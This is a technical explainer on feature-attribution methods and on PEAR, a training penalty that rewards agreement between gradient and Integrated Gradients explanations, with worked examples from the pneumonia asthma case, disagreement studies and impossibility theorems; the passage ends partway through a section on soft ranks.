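# Explainer agreement as a training penalty: can it make models rely on stable, human-interpretable features?

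## What is an explainer, and why train on what it says?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a risk of death. A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to one output, and an explainer is a method that computes these scores for a trained model. Widely used explainers often disagree about the same prediction. An agreement penalty is a term added to the training loss that grows as two explainers' scores diverge. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization). One hope for such penalties is that the model will rely on features that stay predictive when conditions change and that people can understand.

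### Accurate for a bad reason

In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project chose logistic regression anyway.

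A less accurate system in the same comparison learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in lecture slides that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send asthmatics home, even though their lower death rate depended on hospital care.

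The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule too, but they did not observe it in the networks directly. They knew several ways to repair it, such as deleting the asthma feature. They decided against using the networks because there might be similar patterns they could not see, perhaps one that made pregnancy look protective. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that an analyst could set to zero.

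Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model, a sum of one curve per feature plus a few pairwise terms, on 14,199 patients from the same study, with 46 features each. It had the best AUC of the methods they compared, 0.857, and it learned that asthma lowers risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a related model, with an AUC of 0.853, that also learned this pattern, which someone then removed by flattening the asthma term by hand. Ordinary testing could not have caught the error in any of these models. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the bad rule improved the test score.

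Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) retell the case in *Right for the Right Reasons* to motivate training on explanations. They say the predicted outcome was hospital readmission, but in the pneumonia study it was death.

### Shortcut, robust and interpretable features

Asthma, as those models used it, is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions of use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Shape, size and location all fitted the training data equally well, so the data alone could not determine the intended rule.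 The paper also describes a real pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise the hospital from features of the X-ray, such as a metal token, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

A feature is robust to a set of changes in conditions if its relation to the label holds under those changes. The asthma pattern would hold for new patients from the same hospitals but fail under a new admission policy.

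A human-interpretable feature is one that a person can name and understand. Interpretable features need not be robust, as the example of asthma shows. Robust features need not be interpretable either, at least in principle. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that text classifiers may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that no reader could make sense of. A pattern in those numbers could still be reliable. Geirhos and colleagues add that matching the human decision rule is not always the aim, since in medicine one may want to do better than people do.

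Part of the literature ties the two properties much more closely, but it uses "robust" to mean surviving a tiny, hostile change to the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes chosen to fool a model) to "non-robust features", which are highly predictive, brittle and incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) restates this view, describing robust features as the ones people can perceive. Grass behind a cow is easy to see and should survive a good deal of pixel noise, but a model that uses it to recognize cows is relying on a shortcut. The link is disputed even in this narrow sense. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with meaningful ones, and are more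 interpretable than they look. From here on, "robust" means stable under changed conditions unless the text specifies small perturbations.

### Five explainers

Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for one class, and $x_i$ for feature $i$ of the input $x$. The simplest explainer is the input gradient (Grad), the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly:

$$\text{Grad}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

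The gradient takes little compute, but it can miss an input's contribution where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output of 1 is entirely due to $x$.

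Their own method, Integrated Gradients (IntGrad), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IntGrad}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the feature gets the full score of 1. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

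The baseline represents the absence of the features and is typically a black image or an all-zero embedding. The attributions depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, each feature receives an attribution of ½. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

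SmoothGrad averages input gradients over $n$ noisy copies of the input. The formula comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

They found that noise of 10–20% of the input's range worked well on images, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In the flat example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a score of about 0.16, because about 16% of the noisy copies land on the slope. The signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model, but Sarpong and Commey write the formula with absolute values inside the average, and the result is no longer the gradient of any such copy.

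LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no derivatives of the model. It switches parts of the input off at random, for example words in a text or patches in an image, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and the coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. Formally, it picks the $g$ that minimises

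$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z'$ records which parts of the copy $z$ are present, $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of words.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ becomes known, taken over all orders in which the $d$ features could be revealed:

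$$\text{SHAP}_i(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

For a linear model with independent features, this reduces to the feature's weight times its difference from the average, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. For most other models, an exact calculation must go through $2^d$ sets of features, so practical versions estimate the scores from a sample.

### Faithful and plausible

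An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. The explanation was useful because it looked absurd and, as far as anyone could tell, correctly described the model. The asthma weight in the pneumonia study was useful for the same reason.

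An absurd explanation can also come from a bad explainer. Gradient maps of images look noisy, with scattered pixels highlighted for no visible reason. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the maps might be faithful and the network might really use those pixels, but they favoured the view that the derivative fluctuates at scales too small to matter. However, they compared SmoothGrad with other explainers by checking whether the highlights fell on the object, which tests plausibility. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving explainer. In a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, IntGrad marked some of the leaf, and the leaf may well have mattered to the network.

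### Putting an attribution into the loss

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Attribution regularisation adds a second number computed from the model's attributions $\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R\big(\phi(f_\theta, x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\lambda$ sets how much the attributions count, and $R$ is large when the attributions have some unwanted property. Ross and colleagues use an $R$ that grows with the input gradient on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. In PEAR, $R$ grows as the attributions from two explainers diverge. Ross and colleagues trace this kind of penalty to Drucker and Le Cun, who in 1992 penalised the overall size of input gradients to improve generalisation.

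Ross and colleagues justify this by arguing that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. But if the explainer is unfaithful, training can lower $R$ by changing the scores while the model keeps relying on the same features.

The penalty also complicates the calculus. Gradient-based training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$, and an attribution such as Grad is already a derivative with respect to $x$. Take a model with one weight, $f(x) = s(wx)$, where $s$ is a smooth S-shaped curve. Its input gradient is $w\,s'(wx)$. If $R$ is the square of that, then

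$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w} = 2w\,s'(wx)\,\big[s'(wx) + wx\,s''(wx)\big]$$

and a second derivative has appeared. (With ReLU in place of $s$ the $s''$ term vanishes almost everywhere, but the other term remains, so the penalty still acts on the weight.) Standard software handles this by differentiating through its own differentiation. The cost rises with IntGrad, where training must differentiate through every step of the path. LIME is harder still to use, since it draws samples and fits a new linear model for each input, and Ross and colleagues warn that repeating this for a whole dataset at every training iteration can be prohibitive. Schwarzschild and colleagues needed differentiable explainers and so trained on Grad and IntGrad.

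### Four things called agreement

Papers use "agreement" and "consistency" for at least four comparisons, each of which varies something different. In the table, $f$ and $g$ are models and $A$ and $B$ are explainers.

| What varies | Attributions compared | Name used here |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer | $\phi^A(f,x)$ and $\phi^B(f,x)$ | explainer agreement |
| The input, slightly | $\phi(f,x)$ and $\phi(f,x+\delta)$ | stability |
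| The trained model | $\phi(f,x)$ and $\phi(g,x)$ | agreement between models |
| Explainer or person | $\phi(f,x)$ and a person's judgement | agreement with a person |

PEAR targets explainer agreement. The standard formal definition of stability, which Sarpong and Commey list among their axioms, requires that the distance between two attributions not exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs. Raw gradients do poorly by that standard. When Smilkov and colleagues changed an image too slightly for a person to see, the partial derivatives at a single pixel changed sharply, although the classification stayed correct.

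*An Interpretable Intensive Care Unit Mortality Risk Calculator* (Ang, Nambiar and colleagues, 2021) compared the most salient features in logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and neural networks. It reported high agreement between the models, with age and blood urea nitrogen commonly among the top features. Such agreement doesn't guarantee that models rely on a feature for a good reason. The rule learner, the logistic regression and the later additive models of pneumonia all predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

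Ross and colleagues compare attributions with a person's annotations. Lundberg and Lee also claim better "consistency with human intuition" for SHAP, but in the same paper they use "consistency" for a different property: if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's score must not fall.

### The hypothesis

This report examines the proposal that training a model to reduce disagreement between explainers will make it rely more on features that are robust and that people can understand. Schwarzschild and colleagues claim less. They write that agreement between explainers does not in itself make a model more interpretable, and they present it as a sanity check that makes the choice of explainer matter less.

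Getting from their claim to the larger one takes several more steps. The penalty has to change which features the model relies on, not just the shape of its function or the scores that explainers give it. The features that gain weight have to be the robust ones, and people have to be able to understand them, which the asthma case shows is a separate requirement. Measured explainer agreement can rise whether or not each of these steps succeeds, so testing the hypothesis also takes evidence about which features the model relies on and how accurate it is when conditions change.

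## Why do explainers disagree about the same model?

Two explainers can disagree because of the shape of the model, because of correlations in the data, or because they measure different quantities. An agreement penalty can only change the model, so how much it can help depends on how much of the disagreement comes from the model's shape.

### How often practitioners meet it

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers in their daily work. Twenty-two (88%) almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen them disagree. The researchers recruited them through the explainability groups and mailing lists of three American companies, so the figures apply to heavy users of these tools, not data scientists in general.

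Most interviewees counted it as a disagreement when two explainers gave different top features (84%), opposite signs (76%) or a different order among the top features (72%). Many (64%) also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. But 24 of the 25 thought different explainers' raw scores were not comparable, so Krishna and colleagues built their metrics only from ranks and signs.

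### Six ways to measure agreement

Suppose a loan model has four features. Explainer A assigns 0.5 to income, −0.4 to debt, 0.3 to age and 0.1 to savings. Explainer B assigns 0.4 to income, 0.6 to debt, 0.1 to age and 0.3 to savings. A ranks the features by absolute value as income, debt, age, savings, and B ranks them as debt, income, savings, age. Four of the metrics use only the top $k$ features, and here $k = 3$.

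| Metric | What it computes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top $k$ that both lists contain | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share of the top $k$ in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share of the top $k$ in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share of the top $k$ in both lists with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings over a chosen set of features | 0.6 |
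| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order | 4/6 |

Write $T_k(A)$ for the set of A's top $k$ features. Feature agreement is then

$$\frac{|T_3(A)\cap T_3(B)|}{3} = \frac{|\{\text{income},\text{debt}\}|}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Rank agreement is 0 because income and debt swap places. All four features move by one position, so the squared rank differences add up to 4, and Spearman's rank correlation is $1 - \frac{6\cdot 4}{4\,(4^2-1)} = 0.6$.

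The same pair of explanations therefore scores anywhere from 0 to 0.67, depending on the metric. The metrics also have different chance levels. With seven features and $k=5$, two top-five lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random lists would average about 0.71. Random rankings would average 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement but only 1/7 on rank agreement.

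### What the tests found

Krishna and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. It covers four datasets, six kinds of model and six explainers. The explainers were Grad, SmoothGrad, IntGrad, LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and Gradient times Input, which multiplies each input gradient by the feature's value. For explainers that rely on sampling, the researchers drew either enough samples for the scores to settle or far more than earlier work had recommended, so random noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

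The COMPAS dataset has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predict whether a commercial tool rated the defendant a high or low risk. With $k=5$, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other metrics, as expected from their chance levels. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Grad agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and IntGrad with Gradient times Input, but pairs with one explainer from each group consistently disagreed more.

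On the German Credit dataset, the models predict default from 20 features of 1,000 loan applicants. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower than on COMPAS for both logistic regression and the neural network. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because more features can be ranked in more ways.

On AG News, a recurrent network sorted news sentences by topic, using words as features. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. LIME's average rank correlation with the other explainers was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113. Grad and Gradient times Input agreed more, with a feature agreement of 0.61.

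On ImageNet photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of the image and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, feature agreement of 0.95 and rank agreement of 0.85. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between IntGrad and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units affects agreement, but the two comparisons also used different explainers, which could account for the difference too.

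On both tabular datasets, explainers disagreed over the neural network about as much as over logistic regression, or more. This is the study's main evidence that part of the disagreement depends on the model.

### How people choose between explainers

In a second study, 25 participants (12 of whom had also given interviews) compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and judged that they mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. This figure depends on which defendants the researchers chose. According to the main text, they selected for high disagreement, but the appendix describes choosing the points that *maximised* rank correlation, which is presumably a writing error.

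When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and Gradient times Input 7.0% of the time. Common reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched intuition better (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing explanations that match intuition favors plausible ones, and would have hidden the asthma rule from anyone who expected asthma to raise the risk of death.

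The paper's headline figure is that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 people who reported encountering disagreements in their own work. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

### A linear model is enough

Explainers can disagree even about a simple linear model such as $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$. Grad scores the features by the gradient, which is $(2, 1)$ everywhere. IntGrad here multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from the baseline. For an input that differs from the baseline by 0.1 in the first feature and by 1 in the second, this gives $(0.2, 1)$. Grad ranks the first feature higher and IntGrad ranks the second higher, so the rank correlation is −1.

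Both results are correct. Raising the first feature by one unit changes the output twice as much as raising the second by one unit. But the output is 1.2 higher at this input than at the baseline, and the second feature accounts for 1.0 of that. Both of the model's weights are visible, so the disagreement can't come from an error about something hidden in the model. It disappears if we multiply the gradient by each feature's distance from the baseline, as IntGrad does, or if we leave that multiplication out of IntGrad.

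### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, found a common form behind eight explainers. Each one fits a simple linear model $g$ to altered copies of the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from (the neighbourhood), and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the altered copy. The weights of $g^*$ are the attributions. The explainers differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. The last column below gives the result for a linear model with weights $w$ and a baseline of zero.

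| Explainer | Altered copies | What $g$ has to match | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | noise that shrinks to nothing | slopes | $w_i$ |
| SmoothGrad | noise of a fixed size | slopes | $w_i$ |
| IntGrad | whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes | $w_i x_i$ |
| Gradient times Input | whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | slopes | $w_i x_i$ |
| LIME | features switched off, close copies weighted more | outputs | $w_i x_i$ |
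| KernelSHAP | features switched off, with Shapley weights | outputs | $w_i x_i$ |

For a curved model, the neighbourhood matters too. Grad and IntGrad disagree on the flat part of the earlier ReLU example because IntGrad's path from the baseline includes the slope and Grad's neighbourhood does not. Han and colleagues prove in a "no free lunch" theorem that if an explanation is nearly exact throughout one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its largest error is at least the distance between $f$ and the simple models. That distance is the best simple model's worst-case error over all inputs. When $f$ is linear, the distance is zero, so the theorem does not imply any error. The disagreement that remains in the linear example comes from multiplying by the input.

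They checked the grouping on 100 test points from a World Health Organization dataset on life expectancy. With linear regression, Grad and SmoothGrad recovered the model's weights, and the other explainers recovered the weights times the input. The same two groups appeared with a neural network. These groups match the pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS, although on AG News, Grad and Gradient times Input agreed despite being in different groups.

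A common way to choose between explainers is to alter the features that each one ranks as unimportant and see how little the model's output changes. Han and colleagues show that the result depends on how the features are altered. When they set those features to zero, the group containing IntGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP did best, but when they added noise instead, Grad and SmoothGrad did best.

### Interactions and correlated features

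Explainers that work by hiding features can disagree for two more reasons. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, illustrate both with the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

The feature $x_1$ is normally distributed around zero, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normally distributed around the value of $x_3$.

The first two features interact, since the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose both equal 1. If an explainer reveals $x_1$ while everything else is unknown, $x_1$ scores 0, because its effect averages out over the two values of $x_2$. If it reveals $x_1$ last, when $x_2$ is already known, $x_1$ scores 3. SHAP averages over all orders of revealing the features and gives 1.5. Herbinger and colleagues call these the pure, full and partial effects, respectively.

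The last two features, $x_3$ and $x_4$, are correlated. Suppose $x_4 = 1$ and an explainer fills in the other features. If it draws them without regard to $x_4$, $x_4$ scores 2. If it draws values that tend to occur with $x_4 = 1$, $x_3$ is usually 1 rather than −1, so it averages about 0.76 and $x_4$ scores about 2.76. The extra 0.76 comes from the correlation in the data, because $x_4$ carries information about $x_3$, which the model also uses.

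GRANITE splits the input space into regions, much as a decision tree does, and leaves the model unchanged. It chooses the splits that reduce disagreement most. Splitting on $x_2$ makes the interaction linear in $x_1$ within each region, so the pure and full effects of $x_1$ are both $3x_1$ where $x_2 = 1$ and both $-3x_1$ where $x_2 = -1$. Splitting on $x_3$ removes the other disagreement, because $x_3$ is then fixed within each region and $x_4$ carries no information about it. The explainers agree after these splits because each explanation covers only one region. The number of regions has to stay small, or people could not understand the result.

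One theorem shows that if two explainers hide features in the same way, their scores differ only by a weighted sum of interaction terms. Another shows that if they treat interactions in the same way, their local scores differ only because the distribution of the hidden features depends on the visible ones. Herbinger and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes from these two sources alone, but this holds only for the family of explainers they define, which hide features and compare outputs. In the linear example, Grad and IntGrad rank the features in opposite orders even though the model has no interactions, and they would do so even if the features were fully independent.

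### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a user can work out from an attribution how the model behaves near an input. Their main theorem covers explainers that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and IntGrad. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

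The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values in an interval wider than the neighbourhood of interest, and the baseline puts some probability on the part of that interval outside the neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models contains every function that behaves in a given way inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this when the behaviour in question is itself piecewise linear.

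Now pick any two local behaviours, such as "rises with this feature" and "falls with this feature", and let a user apply any rule at all to the attribution to decide which one holds. Call the rule's worst-case probability of being right under the first behaviour its specificity, and under the second its sensitivity. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the model reaches exactly 1.

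A model with one feature shows why explainers can disagree. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model is $f(x) = x$. Another rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires a score of $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ for both, although the first model is rising at the input and the second is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model exists for every combination of a local behaviour and a score. The gradient distinguishes these two models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

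This is a worst-case result, and real training might never produce the awkward models. To test that, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets. They checked whether explainers could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by moving each feature up and down by 10% of its range. SHAP and IntGrad were close to chance on both questions. Grad, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every explainer was close to chance, though the test treated each pixel as a feature, and few users would ask about single pixels.

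Explainers can agree perfectly under the theorem, which doesn't compare them with each other. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise it as showing that no explainer can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement is unavoidable. In the one-feature example, SHAP and IntGrad both give a score of 1 for both models, and neither score shows which way the output is moving. So agreement between two complete and linear explainers is poor evidence about what a small change in a feature would do.

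*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a single local explanation is informative about a model only if we also know that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This could be an argument for training on attributions if that training guaranteed a simple function, but high agreement on a set of test inputs doesn't guarantee this. Simplicity may not be enough either, since *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

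### When a disagreement is evidence

Two of the 2026 works narrow what should count as a disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues compare explanations only if both are local or both are global, and only if both score single features or both score groups. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the explainers are based on different choices, such as the baseline or the meaning of a missing feature. On this view, a gap between two explainers is informative only if both are meant to measure the same quantity.

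For training, the useful pairs of explainers measure quantities that differ in general but coincide for a known kind of model. The pure and full effects coincide when there are no interactions, so the gap between them measures interactions. IntGrad coincides with the gradient times the distance from the baseline when the model is linear, so that gap measures how much the slope changes along the path. If two explainers estimate exactly the same quantity, as KernelSHAP and an exact Shapley calculation do, any gap between them is numerical error, not information about the model.

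### What training could remove

Schwarzschild and colleagues want to turn the amount of disagreement into something a developer can control. For Grad and IntGrad, the pair they train on, it is possible to write down what there is to control. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance of feature $i$ from the baseline and $\bar g_i$ the average gradient along the path, so that IntGrad is $\Delta_i \bar g_i$. Then

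$$\text{Grad}_i - \text{IntGrad}_i = \underbrace{(\text{Grad}_i - \bar g_i)}_{\text{shape}} + \underbrace{(1-\Delta_i)\,\bar g_i}_{\text{units}}$$

The shape term comes from the model. It is zero when the gradient at the input equals the average gradient along the path to the input, and training can reduce it by making the function more linear.

The units term comes from the explanation methods. In the linear example, the shape term is zero, so the whole difference of $(1.8, 0)$ comes from units. A developer could remove it without training by converting one score into the other's units. A penalty on the raw difference would also penalize this term, which the model can shrink only by relying less on features whose distance from the baseline is far from 1. Comparing ranks instead of raw scores doesn't avoid the problem. If the second weight stays at 1 and the first is positive, Grad and IntGrad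 rank the features in the same order at that input only if the first weight is below 1 or above 10. The correct first weight is 2, so either change would make the model worse.

Interactions are also part of the model, so training can suppress them, but this makes the model less accurate if the outcome depends on them. Training can't remove correlations, because they are in the data. In the GRANITE example, let the weights on $x_3$ and $x_4$ be $a$ and $b$. The pure effect of $x_4$ then differs between the two ways of filling in hidden features by $a$ times the expected value of $x_3$, and the pure effect of $x_3$ differs by $b\,x_3$. Both differences are zero only if $a$ and $b$ are zero, so the model would have to ignore both features.

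Nobody has split the measured disagreement into these parts, but logistic regression gives a rough idea of how much comes from the explanation methods. The model is linear except for a final S-shaped curve, so training could do little to make it more linear. Explainers still disagreed about it on COMPAS and German Credit, in some comparisons about as much as they did about the neural network.

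## How does an agreement penalty work, and what has it achieved?

PEAR changes only the model's training loss. One setting controls how much training favours agreement between Grad and IntGrad over accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues present PEAR as the first attempt to train a model both to be accurate and to make local explainers agree. Some earlier methods combined several explainers' scores for an already trained model into a new score.

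### The loss, step by step

For each training example, PEAR computes the task loss, here cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class). It then computes two attribution vectors for the same input, $a$ from Grad and $b$ from IntGrad, each with one score per feature.

Two correlations compare the vectors. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves:

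$$p(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Spearman correlation, $s(a,b)$, applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores. PEAR ranks features by the absolute size of their scores, so $s$ ignores signs. Both correlations run from −1 to 1. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big[\,1 - \mu\, s(a,b) - (1-\mu)\,p(a,b)\,\big]$$

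where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ lie between 0 and 1. Most of the experiments use $\mu = 0.75$, which came from a coarse grid search, so ranks count three times as much as raw scores.

The printed version of this loss has a plus sign where the formula above has minus signs. Training minimises the loss, so the printed version would reduce agreement between the explainers. The paper describes the term as a measure of disagreement, and agreement rose in its experiments, so the experiments presumably used the minus signs. (The constant 1 makes the penalty zero at perfect agreement and has no effect on training.) The printed correlations also omit the centring in the denominator, so two identical rankings of seven features would score 28/140, or 0.2, although the paper's own example reports a Spearman correlation of 1.00. Both look like notation errors. The README of pear-xai, the software package that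 Schwarzschild and colleagues released, gives no formula to check against.

The loan model from the previous section shows how the numbers combine. Suppose Grad gives income, debt, age and savings the scores (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and IntGrad gives them (0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3). More debt lowers this applicant's score, but averaged over the path from the baseline it raises the score. The Spearman correlation is 0.6, as before, and the Pearson correlation is

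$$p = \frac{-0.155}{\sqrt{0.4475 \times 0.13}} \approx -0.64$$

The weighted average is $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times (-0.64) \approx 0.29$, so the penalty is 0.71. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, the task loss is 0.22. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the total loss is $0.5 \times 0.22 + 0.5 \times 0.71 \approx 0.47$, and about three quarters of it comes from the penalty.

If training changed the slope for debt at this applicant from −0.4 to 0.4, the penalty would fall to 0.44. That calculation doesn't depend on whether more debt should raise or lower the score, which only the task loss carries information about.

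### Why the loss uses two correlations

The largest scores dominate Pearson correlation. For example, the vectors (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have a Pearson correlation above 0.999 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.2, because their three small features are in opposite orders. A penalty based only on Pearson correlation would do little to align the order of the small features, but pairwise rank agreement counts every pair of features equally.

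Spearman correlation has the opposite weakness, because PEAR's ranks ignore signs. In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, two vectors with the same magnitudes but different signs have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83.

They preferred correlations to a direct measure such as squared error because explainers score features on different scales. For instance, some explainers' scores must add up to a fixed total, while others' need not. But correlation also ignores a constant added to every score. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) agree perfectly on both correlation measures, although the first gives the third feature no influence and the second gives it nearly as much as the others.

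The effect of the mix on accuracy depends on the dataset. With $\lambda = 0.5$, networks trained on the Electricity dataset reached 81.5% accuracy with Pearson correlation alone and 79.6% with Spearman correlation alone. On California Housing, Spearman did better, at 83.7% against 80.3% for Pearson. The penalty trades accuracy against explainer agreement, and the best $\mu$ also varied with the agreement metric. Anyone using the penalty therefore has two extra settings to tune, $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

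### Soft ranks and second derivatives

Ordinary ranks are a problem for gradient-based training because a small change in a score usually leaves its rank unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and the ranks jump when two scores cross. PEAR replaces them with soft ranks, which vary continuously, using the software package torchsort.

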